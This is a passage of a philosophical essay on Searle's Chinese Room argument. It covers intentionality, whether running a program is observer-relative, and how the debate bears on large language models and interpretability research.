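Searle's demand for an explanation of meaning also applies to his own view. In 1980 he asked what his knowledge of the meanings of English words consists in, and why nobody could give it to a machine. He answered that he is an organism with a certain biological structure, which can produce perception, action, understanding and learning under certain conditions. He thus identifies where to look for an explanation of meaning but does not provide one.

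Searle's comparison with the liquidity of water does not explain how the brain produces meaning. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the brain causes mental states, which are higher-level features of the brain, just as molecules make water liquid. But we can explain why water is liquid. Its molecules attract each other but can still slide past one another, so the water flows and takes the shape of its glass. Nobody can give a similar explanation of why the firing of certain neurons is a thought about hamburgers.

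The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains can't understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle would reply that we know from our own case that brains produce thoughts with content, even if we don't know how. That is fair, since people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they could explain it. But because Searle doesn't know which features of the brain matter, he can't exclude computation by pointing to the real cause. He has to exclude it with his third axiom, so he can't use the brain's "causal powers" to support that axiom.

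Churchland and Churchland pointed out that an artificial mind would not need all the causal powers of a brain, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. They thought experiments would have to determine which ones it would need. As an example, they cited Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology, who had built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea on chips, using knowledge of the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea. The chips responded to real light and sound in real time, and their output was very similar to that of the organs, although they contained no neurochemicals. The Churchlands did not claim that the artificial retina could see, and since the chips were special circuits and not programs, they don't show that a program would be enough. But they are evidence that at least some of perception depends on how a system handles signals and not on its chemistry.

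Boden added that nerve tissue seems a suitable material for thought only because we already know that it thinks. Without this knowledge, nobody looking at a brain would guess what it does, just as nobody would guess that leaves make sugar from air and water. If silicon seems unsuitable, that may be little reason to conclude that it can't think.

### Original and derived intentionality

Searle's belief that brains have something computers lack also rests on a contrast between thoughts and written words. Written words have derived intentionality, which means they are about things only because people interpret them that way. If everything got its meaning from something else, nothing would have any, so it seems that something must have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle calls this kind intrinsic and thinks that human and animal minds have it. He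 wrote in 1980 that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them.

Dennett denied that the difference is deep. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes a drinks machine made to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and it delivers a drink. If a metal slug of the right size has the same effect, the machine has made a mistake. Its owner then moves it to Panama, where a local coin triggers the same state. Once the machine has been chosen to accept that coin, the state indicates the Panamanian coin, and an American quarter would cause a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the state's meaning depends on what the machine is for.

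Searle regards the machine's intentionality as derived, but Dennett thinks our own states get their meaning in much the same way. On his view, natural selection favored brain states that helped our ancestors find food and avoid predators, and those states mean what they do because of the jobs they were selected for. He compares us to a robot built to protect its builder's frozen body for several centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots, and it may come to pursue goals its builder never thought of, but its intentionality still derives from the builder's purposes. If we are survival machines for our genes, our intentionality is also derived, and it comes from natural selection, a process that has no thoughts.

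In a footnote to his 1982 letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that Dennett could not have shown how to get from syntax to semantics, because Dennett does not believe that anything literally has intrinsic intentional states. Searle thought this view denies the facts a theory of mind has to explain. When McCarthy wrote that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false.

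Searle can also resist the comparison with genes. Natural selection explains why we have blood that carries oxygen, but the blood still literally carries oxygen. Our thoughts could also have meanings of their own, even if evolution explains how we came to have them. So Dennett has not shown that our intentionality is derived in the same way as a written word's.

But if Searle defends original intentionality in this way, he has to admit that a process with no purposes of its own can produce states with real meaning. It is then no longer obvious that a machine's symbols can only get their meaning from its users. A robot might learn by trial and error which of its internal states help it find a charging point, without its users ever looking at those states or deciding what they stand for. Searle can still say that the states mean nothing, but he needs a reason other than that nobody gave them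 a meaning.

### Where the charge of confused levels needs a theory of meaning

Each of the theories discussed here has different consequences for the room:

| What gives symbols their meaning | A room that only exchanges text | A computer in a robot's body |
|---|---|---|
| Relations among internal symbols (Rapaport) | could understand, if its network is rich enough | could understand |
| The right causal contact with things (Fodor in 1980) | could not understand | could understand |
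| Basic symbols that depend on sorting what the senses deliver (Harnad) | could not understand | could have meaningful symbols, though perhaps no feeling |
| Causal powers of the brain (Searle) | could not understand by running its program | could not understand by running its program |

Hofstadter and Dennett's point that the man is at the wrong level is compatible with every row of this table. They can use it whenever Searle puts the man inside a new machine and reports that the man still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Without the man's report, Searle can rely only on the third axiom, which he has not shown to be true in the sense he needs.

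Even if the man is the wrong one to ask, concluding that the system understands requires a theory of meaning. Someone who thinks the paper room understands Chinese needs a theory like Rapaport's, in which relations among symbols are enough for meaning. If Fodor or Harnad is right, nothing in that room understands stories about hamburgers at any level of description, because none of its symbols is connected to hamburgers in the right way. Searle would then be right about his own example, though the man's failure to understand Chinese would not be the reason.

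## Whether a level of description is a fact or an interpretation

Anyone who thinks the room understands Chinese because of its program has to assume that the room really runs that program. If it ran the program only in the sense that we can describe it that way, whether it understood Chinese would also depend on how we described it. Hofstadter and Dennett therefore need the higher level to be a fact about the system. In 1990 Searle began to argue that running a program is never a fact about the system itself.

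### The stomach and the wall

In 1980, Searle objected that the systems reply would make stomachs understand, because "there is a level of description at which my stomach does information processing". Since anyone could choose to describe a stomach this way, he concluded that a theory of mind must distinguish minds from other things by a difference "intrinsic to the systems". Otherwise, he argued, people could decide that hurricanes have minds and human beings don't.

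Searle did not at first doubt that a computer really runs its program. He called this a mistake in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He had already argued that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

Searle compared computers with carburettors, which can also be made of many materials. Pylyshyn had suggested that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking, but nobody suggests making a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle argued that a computer needs no particular physical feature, only states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, and that we can treat the states of anything that way.

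Searle's best-known example is the wall behind him, which he said was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs, so if strong AI were true, it would understand Chinese.

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states, but he did not think this would help his opponents, because syntax would still exist only relative to an observer. Preston therefore separates this argument from the one about the wall. In his reconstruction, a mental state's content does not depend on any observer, but whether something is computing does, so computing can never be enough for content. Searle repeated the argument in *The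 Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he wrote that syntactic states "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder" (quoted in Endicott, *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*).

Searle allowed that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi, but he thought a computation is more than a pattern. He compared this to finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which would not function as chairs until someone used or regarded them as such. His opponents can therefore ask whether a mind needs computation in his sense or only the pattern.

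### One gate with two names

Block's gate is an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which voltage stands for 1. It shows how much of a program an observer supplies. In the version below, the output wire has a high voltage only when both input wires do.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 (AND) | If high means 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
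| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Nothing in the device makes one reading correct and the other wrong, so Searle is right that an observer has something to choose.

The choice is limited, however. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. The device can compute only two of them if all three wires use the same code, and only eight if we choose the code for each wire separately. No code makes it output a 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so someone would have to rewire it to compute that function.

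Sometimes renaming the symbols does not even change the rules. If we swap 0 and 1 everywhere on the clerk's card for adding, we get the same eight rules in a different order. Making the same swap throughout her written sum, including the 0 above the right-hand column and the last carry, turns 6 + 7 = 13 into 9 + 8 + 1 = 18, which is also correct.

*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir 2022) separates the choice of what states stand for from the choice of how to group them. A device like one Shagrir has discussed gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a medium output otherwise. The device is an AND gate if only high counts as 1, and an OR gate if medium also counts as 1. The first reading ignores the difference between low and medium, and the second ignores the difference between medium and high,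 so swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not turn one reading into the other.

One response is that a device's causal organization determines what it computes. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, which defends Frances Egan's account, treats the way a device reacts to voltages as a fact about that organization. It treats what the voltages represent as a "gloss" that neither explains the device's behaviour nor determines which computation it performs.

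A supporter of strong AI can make a similar point about a whole computer. If engineers swapped the names of the two voltages, the screen would still show the same Chinese answers to the same questions. The names depend on the engineers, but the pattern of causes that produces the answers does not. Strong AI requires only the pattern, provided that "program" means the pattern and not the names.

### Liquid water and running programs

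Searle also relies on higher levels. In The New York Review of Books, he compared mental states with the liquidity of water, assuming that something can belong to a higher level and still exist whether or not anyone describes it. He therefore needs to explain why a running program is different.

In his 1990 address, Searle wrote that, physically speaking, there is no separate program level, because a running program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. But the same reasoning would show that water isn't really liquid, because water's liquidity has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules.

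We often explain what a computer does by naming its program. Pressing a key has a certain effect because the machine is running the text editor vi, and would have a different effect in emacs. Searle thought that such explanations refer to the programmer's intentions, much as we might explain how a novel begins by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. Apart from those intentions, he thought, a pattern lets us predict a machine's later stages from earlier ones but does not explain how it works. This seems too strict, because someone who found a computer of unknown origin could work out its program and explain why each key did what it did without knowing anything about who wrote it.

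A better contrast for Searle is between water, which flows without anyone assigning a meaning to its molecules, and a logic gate, which is an AND gate only under a code that assigns truth values to voltages. This shows that being an AND gate differs from being liquid. But the gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are, whatever the code, and that fact is as independent of observers as liquidity.

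The same distinction helps with what Searle calls the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining a mind by assuming a little person inside it. He describes a computer that multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. It adds in binary, and at the lowest level it only prints and erases 0s and 1s. Dennett thought that breaking a task down like this removes the need for an intelligent agent inside the machine. Searle replied that someone still has to read the voltages at the lowest level as 0s and 1s. But one voltage can switch another without anyone reading either. A reader is needed only to interpret the result as 48. Whether anything in a machine could mean 48 without a reader is the same question about semantics as before.

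### A code fixed in advance

In the 1981 "Reflections", Hofstadter and Dennett answered the worry that minds would turn up everywhere. They asked why the bubbles in a fizzy drink could not encode a Chopin piano concerto, or the holes in Swiss cheese the history of the United States, if a churning stomach could contain all the complexity of thought. They can with a suitable code, but nobody can specify that code without already knowing what they want to read. Hofstadter and Dennett therefore required a mapping that "remains constant in time", and denied that any such mapping would show that a liver or a car engine contains a system that keeps its own representations up to date.

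The wall fails this test. To match its molecules with a run of WordStar, Searle would have to record what the molecules did, write out what WordStar did, and pair the two step by step. The resulting list would be no use for the next step, so he would have to look at both again and add another pair.

The gate passes the test under both readings. One engineer can take high voltage to mean 1 and another can take it to mean 0, and both codes will still work tomorrow. Requiring a constant code therefore excludes arbitrary readings, but it does not always leave exactly one.

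Hofstadter and Dennett did not say how complicated a code may be. A list that somehow covered everything the wall would ever do would also stay the same over time. To exclude such a list, they need a reason to prefer short codes to long lists.

### Patterns that make prediction easier

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave such a reason. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description.

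Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on next. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An observer who notices the glider can predict where it will be in 400 steps without calculating what each cell does in between. He also described a huge arrangement of cells that works as a computer playing chess. Someone who knew this could predict a good deal about the grid by looking for a good chess move, at the risk of occasionally being wrong.

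Describing the wall as running WordStar gives no such saving. Suppose a run has a million steps, and at each one the program is in one of about 1,000 states. Listing the run takes about 10 bits per step, or 10 million bits in total. The code that matches the wall's movements with the run must contain all of this information, and it still doesn't predict any molecule's next movement. Millhouse (2021) makes the requirement explicit by holding that a system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can compute the interpretation. Suñé and Martínez define real patterns in a related way, using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

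"AND" and "OR" are equally short descriptions of the gate and predict its behavior equally well. Dennett could accept both, since he allowed that two people might find different real patterns in the same data, with no further fact to decide between them. His test therefore shows that the gate has a pattern without showing that only one description of it is correct.

Searle had conceded that patterns allow prediction, but he argued that little follows from this. For example, we could describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. The equation is useful, but the nail computes nothing. Dennett's test gives the right result here too, because the equation is enough to make the prediction and the word "computes" adds nothing. An observer who stopped thinking of the chess computer in terms of chess, however, would lose a shortcut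 for predicting what it does. That makes the chess level real, but it does not show that anything in the grid understands chess. Hurricanes are also real patterns that help us predict the weather, and they understand nothing.

### What would have happened otherwise

In 1988 Putnam gave a more careful version of the argument about the wall. He considered a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. We can therefore define one state, a, that covers everything the rock went through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and another, b, for the remaining three minutes. The rock then alternates between a and b as the machine alternates between A and B. Putnam argued that in this way every ordinary object realizes every machine of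 this kind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that this matches only a single run. To realize a machine, an object must go into state b whenever it is in state a, however it reached a. Slightly different radiation might have left the rock in neither state. The object must also have counterparts for transitions that the machine could make but never does. WordStar would have done something else if the user had pressed a different key, and Chalmers thought it almost certain that nothing in the wall corresponds to this.

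Chalmers then found these conditions still too easy to meet. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial meets them for every machine that takes no input. For machines with inputs and outputs, a device meets them if it gives the right outputs, has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. In his example, a machine prints 0 for every number it receives. With a dial and a record, it would count as a machine that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 whatever the answer. Block's jukebox might likewise count as running any program that gives the same replies.

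Chalmers therefore added that a program's state usually has many parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate region of the object. What each region does next must depend on the others as the program specifies. An object could still meet this condition if every region kept a record of all the others. Even with only three regions, though, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers admitted that such an object is conceivable and that his definition wrongly includes it, but it could not exist in practice.

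The gate realizes both AND and OR by these standards, since it responds correctly to all four pairs of inputs, even pairs that nobody ever uses. Chalmers accepted that computation is observer-relative in the weak sense that an object realizes many machines and we choose which to talk about, but he held that whether it realizes a particular one is an objective question.

Searle had already said that no stricter definition would help, because someone would still have to assign the states their roles. But Chalmers's definition requires only that a suitable correspondence exist. A device and a program can have the same structure even if nobody has compared them, just as two staircases can have the same number of steps even if nobody has counted them. If Searle wants to reserve the word "computation" for things people use, supporters of strong AI can give up the word and speak of causal structure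 instead.

Chalmers's requirement creates a difficulty. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program does on one input. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's. He concludes that feelings cannot be explained functionally. Maudlin's water machine raised a similar difficulty, and both are more serious for feelings than for understanding.

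### Description and organization

The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, distinguishes levels of description from levels of organization. A level of description is a convenient way of talking, and it is also a level of organization if something in nature behaves roughly as described. Explaining plants by their intentions may once have been useful, but their biochemistry turned out to be simple enough to explain them without intentions, so plant intentions were only ever a way of talking. Cells, tissues and herds are levels of organization. Hobbs argues that we should believe in the things our most successful theories refer to, because their existence best explains why the theories succeed.

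Describing the wall as running WordStar is not even a useful level of description, because it doesn't help anyone predict or explain anything about the wall. The gate's response to its inputs is a level of organization, and is necessary for circuit theory. Whether we label the gate "AND" or "OR" in the circuit diagram is a matter of convenience.

Hobbs applied the distinction to the idea that the brain manipulates symbols, and left the question open. Symbols might prove as real in psychology as organs are in physiology, or researchers might one day explain behaviour directly from neurons and no longer need symbols. He thought that the rules in ordinary computers really do exist in the data structures.

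He also accused Searle of believing in nothing except matter and conscious experience, and of denying that one piece of matter can contain two entities at different levels. This goes too far, because Searle accepts higher-level properties such as liquidity and solidity. Searle could even adopt Hobbs's distinction and call liquidity a level of organization but a program only a level of description. He would then have to show that the best theory of a computer can leave out its program, and the wall and gate examples don't show this.

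### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define the relation between a physical system and an abstract machine mathematically. Let f describe how the physical system changes between times t and t′, and let g describe how the machine changes. A code φ assigns to each state y of the machine a set of physical states, and no two of these sets overlap. The physical system emulates the machine if, for every y and all such times,

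f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

Whenever the system starts in a physical state that stands for y, it ends in one that stands for whatever the machine would turn y into.

They do not expect this to pick out a single computation. Brains and insect colonies come with no specification of what they compute, and the same system can often emulate infinitely many machines. For example, if we consider only the starting states in which the memory of a general-purpose computer contains a certain program, we can treat the computer as a machine built for that program alone. They therefore ask which set of machines a system emulates. For a given kind of code, that question has an answer that does not depend on anyone's purposes.

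They also point out that people usually require, without saying so, that the code not do the computing itself. One way to enforce this is to limit how long encoding and decoding may take. This limit rules out the wall as an implementation of WordStar, because Searle could not write the wall's code without first running WordStar somewhere else. Swapping 0 and 1 takes almost no work, so both names for the gate remain valid.

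*When does a control system compute?* (2026) gives users a larger role. It describes a cycle in which someone encodes an abstract problem in a device, the device changes physically, and someone reads its final state as the answer. On this account, a computer is an engineered system, unlike the natural systems that scientists model. This is close to Searle's comparison with chairs, and neither the wall nor an unused brain would be a computer. But the cycle works only if the result agrees closely enough with the abstract calculation. Engineers can choose the code, but they have to debug a faulty device because calling it correct doesn't make it correct.

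Others conclude that thinking cannot be computation, because one system can implement many computations at once. Hemmo and Shenker argue that if a mind is a computation in the brain, a single brain might implement two whole minds at once. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* extends this to computers. It argues that if a computer could have a mind, it would have many, all unaware of one another, and takes this as a reason to deny that thinking is computation.

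Whether this follows depends on what counts as a different computation. Under Chalmers's definition, swapping 0 and 1 does not change the causal structure, so it gives no reason to count a second mind. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* acknowledges that Chalmers uses a different notion of computation from its own. If a system has two separate causal structures, each rich enough for a mind, Chalmers accepts that there would be two minds, and he gives the Chinese Room as an example. This is not a contradiction, though many people will find it hard to believe.

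### The program in the Chinese Room

Searle's claim that programs exist only for observers has little effect on his own thought experiment. In the 1990 address, he made an exception for a person who computes by consciously following rules. In that case, he wrote, there is a program level "intrinsic to the system", and it explains what the person does. The man in the room is such a person, so by Searle's own account the room really runs its program. His claim about observers applies only when silicon or neurons do the man's work.

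The room also differs from the stomach in the way Hofstadter and Dennett required. The code for reading its answers is the Chinese language, which existed before the rule book and stays the same throughout the conversation. No equally independent code turns the products of digestion into sensible answers to questions. The room's ability to answer in good Chinese is therefore a fact that people outside could discover without inventing anything. Searle would reply that the answers have only derived intentionality, because Chinese speakers gave the symbols their meanings. A fixed code and the right causal structure don't refute this reply, since both can be present even if no one in the room means what the answers say.

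## What language models add to the dispute

Searle had to ask his readers to imagine a program that could pass for a native Chinese speaker, because no such program existed in 1980. Language models now hold long conversations in Chinese, so both sides can apply their arguments to a real program. Unlike Schank's programs, though, a language model follows rules that nobody wrote.

### From rules about symbols to arithmetic

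Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes how a language model produces text. The model breaks the text into tokens and replaces each with a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then change these lists. A step called attention compares the tokens with one another, so a word's numbers come to depend on its context. For example, "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". At the end, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

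A training program sets the model's parameters. It hides the next word of a text, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers write the training program and design the layers, but they don't write any rules about restaurants.

Suppose the man in the room runs such a model. He looks up the numbers for each Chinese symbol in a table, then does only arithmetic until he has a score for every symbol he could hand back. If there were only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, he would raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and he rolls dice to choose a symbol with those probabilities. Searle's original rules at least told the man which Chinese symbols went with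 which, whereas in this version he handles Chinese only at the beginning and the end.

If Searle's argument is sound, it covers language models too. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the journalist Robert Wright said that the school of AI that relied on formal rules for manipulating symbols had lost. But a language model is still formal in Searle's sense, because a person can multiply numerals by their shapes alone. Rolling dice wouldn't help the man in the room understand Chinese either. He could even carry out the training by hand, adjusting billions of numbers without learning what any of the texts were about. Searle had already given the Churchlands a similar answer when he said that one man could do the same computation as a neural network.

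Language models make it harder to say where any meaning would have come from. Schank's programmers knew which of their symbols stood for the waitress in a restaurant story, so Searle could trace any apparent meaning back to them. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers inside a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether they stand for anything.

### The levels within one model

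Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco. At the lowest level that matters to the program, the computer multiplies and adds numbers, while at the highest level a polite assistant gives the right answer. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) expects people will need to understand these systems in both psychological and computational terms, much as they have been trying to understand themselves.

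Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, look for a level in between, which they describe in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the space of possible lists of numbers, and it is active to the extent that a list points that way. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activity of 5 for the list (3, 4), because 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and an activity of 0 for the list (4, −3). A circuit is a group of connected calculations that together do a particular job, such as working out one feature from others.

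A language model clearly performs arithmetic and produces answers. It is less obvious whether there is a level between the two that corresponds to concepts, because the model might also produce its answers from a huge collection of shallow word statistics. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this deflationary picture to Block's lookup machine. A literal list of answers would be far too big to store, but a model could still rely on superficial correlations without one.

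### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz start with a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic examined the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal numbers as combinations of a few features chosen from millions. One feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and under various descriptions, and when the model was given pictures of the bridge.

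The researchers checked what else activated the feature, in case it represented bridges or landmarks in general, and found that it reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of its normal answer that it was an AI and had no physical form.

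This is good evidence that the level of features is a fact about the model. Unlike Searle's description of the wall as running WordStar, "the bridge feature is active" is a short description that also applies to texts nobody has tried yet. Someone who changes the feature can predict roughly how the answers will change. The description therefore passes Dennett's test for real patterns, and changing the feature provides the kind of evidence about other circumstances that Chalmers's definition requires.

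Whether the feature is about the bridge is harder to establish. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, any system that predicts text well has to contain quantities that correlate with whatever the text describes, but correlating with something is not enough to represent it. They cite recent proposals that a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour towards that thing and helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds. The experiment with the amplified feature supports the causal part. Searle could answer that the feature still leads only to more symbols, and that the researchers supplied the name "bridge feature". But the researchers did not have the freedom he gave the man's interpreters, because their predictions would have failed if they had named the feature after the Brooklyn Bridge.

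Another answer resembles Dennett's account of the drinks machine. Mollo and Millière, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, argue that training gives a model's internal states functions by selecting them for their effects. A state could then misrepresent something without anyone having interpreted it. But training rewards predicting words, so the bridge feature's function, if it has one, might be to indicate the bridge or only to indicate that the text is about the bridge. Fodor had the same problem with his robot's hamburger symbol. The feature also responds to pictures, which counts somewhat against the reading on which it indicates only the text's subject, though pictures too reach the model as numbers that people have prepared.

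### A network that worked out how to add

The clerk who added 6 and 7 got her eight rules from someone who knew arithmetic, but small networks have learned rules that nobody gave them, through a process called grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. At first the network seemed only to memorize its examples. Much later, it suddenly began to answer questions outside its training examples correctly. In such cases, the network's internal complexity usually falls at about the same time.

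In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had gone through this change. They had trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is how a clock with 113 hours would add, just as nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock on an ordinary clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network saw only 30% of them in training. The researchers found that it represented the numbers as angles and combined them with the rule

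cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

In effect, it turned the hand of a clock by one number and then by the other.

Nobody had told the network this rule, or that its tokens stood for numbers. Nobody could have worked out from its answers alone whether it was using the rule or 12,769 stored results, which is the kind of difference that matters to Block. Beckmann and Queloz say a network has "principled understanding", the highest of their three kinds, when it develops a compact circuit. The other two are conceptual understanding, which requires features, and understanding of the state of the world, which requires factual connections between features.

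Searle would have little reason to object to the experiment, since he never denied that machines can calculate. The network's tokens could stand for days in a 113-day cycle just as well as for numbers, and nothing in the network would determine which. If understanding consists mainly in grasping how things are related, as Beckmann and Queloz assume, then a circuit that captures those relations has much of what understanding requires. But Searle asked how the symbols come to mean anything, and a neater method of relating them doesn't explain that.

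These results also complicate the systems reply. Beckmann and Queloz find that language models use many mechanisms side by side. A model may recite one sentence from memory, guess another from shallow correlations and work out a third with a general method. The same system could then answer one question with understanding and the next without it, so it would be too simple to say that it does or doesn't understand Chinese.

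### Asking the higher level about itself

Searle's only evidence came from the man in the room, who could not report on the higher levels. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for evidence from the level above in an experiment that *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarizes. He added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity and checked whether the model's reports about its own state reflected the change. He concluded that current models have a limited form of introspective awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on the context. Even one of the best models noticed and named the concept in only about a fifth of the trials.

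When the model did name the concept, it could not have got it from the conversation, where the concept never appeared, so something inside the model connected the altered state with the report. This goes beyond the conversations Searle imagined, in which nobody could check what the answers said about the speaker. But a dashboard warning light also reports an internal state, and nobody thinks a car understands that it is low on oil. Fenoglio accepts that such results document causal connections between internal states and reports, but denies that they make the model a participant in giving and asking for reasons.

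### Who or what is talking

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google writes about his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's early chatbots. He sometimes found it hard to shake the idea that a "who", not an "it", was on the other side of the screen. *Transforming Agency* (2024) attributes such impressions to users, who readily project a partner onto anything that answers coherently enough.

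The computer scientist Murray Shanahan prefers to say that the model plays a role. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), he and Beth Singler describe it as playing a character, such as a helpful assistant or a witty companion, and refining that part as the conversation goes on. They suggest that if the model discusses its own consciousness, we might think of it as playing a character who discusses such things. This lets people use ordinary psychological language about chatbots without taking every claim literally.

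Hofstadter and Dennett's Chinese woman was both a character with opinions and the one who understood Chinese. Shanahan's framing separates the character from whatever would understand Chinese. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to answer in Chinese as a pirate and then as a nun. The memories of the sea belong only to the pirate, but the Chinese is equally good in both roles. If anything here understands Chinese, it is more plausibly whatever plays the roles than either character.

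What plays the roles is itself in dispute. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out Chalmers's candidates, each of which has a counterpart in the Chinese Room:

| Candidate | In a chatbot | Counterpart in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained network with its parameters | the rule book |
| Physical instance | the hardware running the model at a given time | one man with one copy of the book |
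| Virtual instance | one model's part in one conversation, on whatever hardware | one conversation carried on from the same book, by whichever men |
| Thread | a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another | one conversation, even if a different book replaces the first halfway through |

A data centre in New York may produce a chatbot's first reply, one in Texas the second and one in California the third. If the speaker were a physical instance, the user would have talked to three speakers. A company may also switch between two models during a conversation, which would break up a virtual instance. Chalmers therefore favours the thread as the speaker. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance, even where the model changes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the continuing speaker is a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

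In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls what we talk to a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, without assuming that threads have minds. Roughly, it has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the belief, whether or not it really does. This settles what "you" refers to when someone types it to a chatbot, but leaves open whether anything there understands the word.

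*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that the characters have minds. It compares a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which several people create characters together. It rejects the view that the user is only pretending, like the castaway in a film who talks to his volleyball. It also rejects the view that a model with a mind simulates a character without one. The game is an awkward comparison for this argument because only the human players understand anything. When a player speaks for an elf, we don't usually think that the elf also understands English.

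The systems reply and the virtual mind reply have different implications for chatbots. A supporter of the systems reply would attribute understanding to the model, the hardware and the text of the conversation taken together. But the same model can serve thousands of conversations at once and defend opposite opinions in them, so it is unclear where one system stops and the next begins. Cole devised his argument about the Chinese and Korean speakers for this sort of case. It is easier for the virtual mind reply, which allows a separate speaker for each conversation. Its supporters then have to accept that closing a chat window might end, or at least suspend, something that understands Chinese.

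### The case that the words mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a conclusion close to Searle's on different grounds. They argue that words have literal meaning only if a speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have none of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means the baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention helped to determine what she said. Similarly, a speaker who says that there is something in the boot may mean a shoe or part of a car, depending on the kind of English she intends to speak. They extend this to all words, since any sound or mark could have had a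 different meaning. If a language model has no intentions, nothing determines which of the possible meanings its words have.

Searle's defenders can explain why chatbots are useful without understanding language. Readers interpret the output as they would a person's words and may gain knowledge from it, just as people learn the time from a sundial, which has no intentions.

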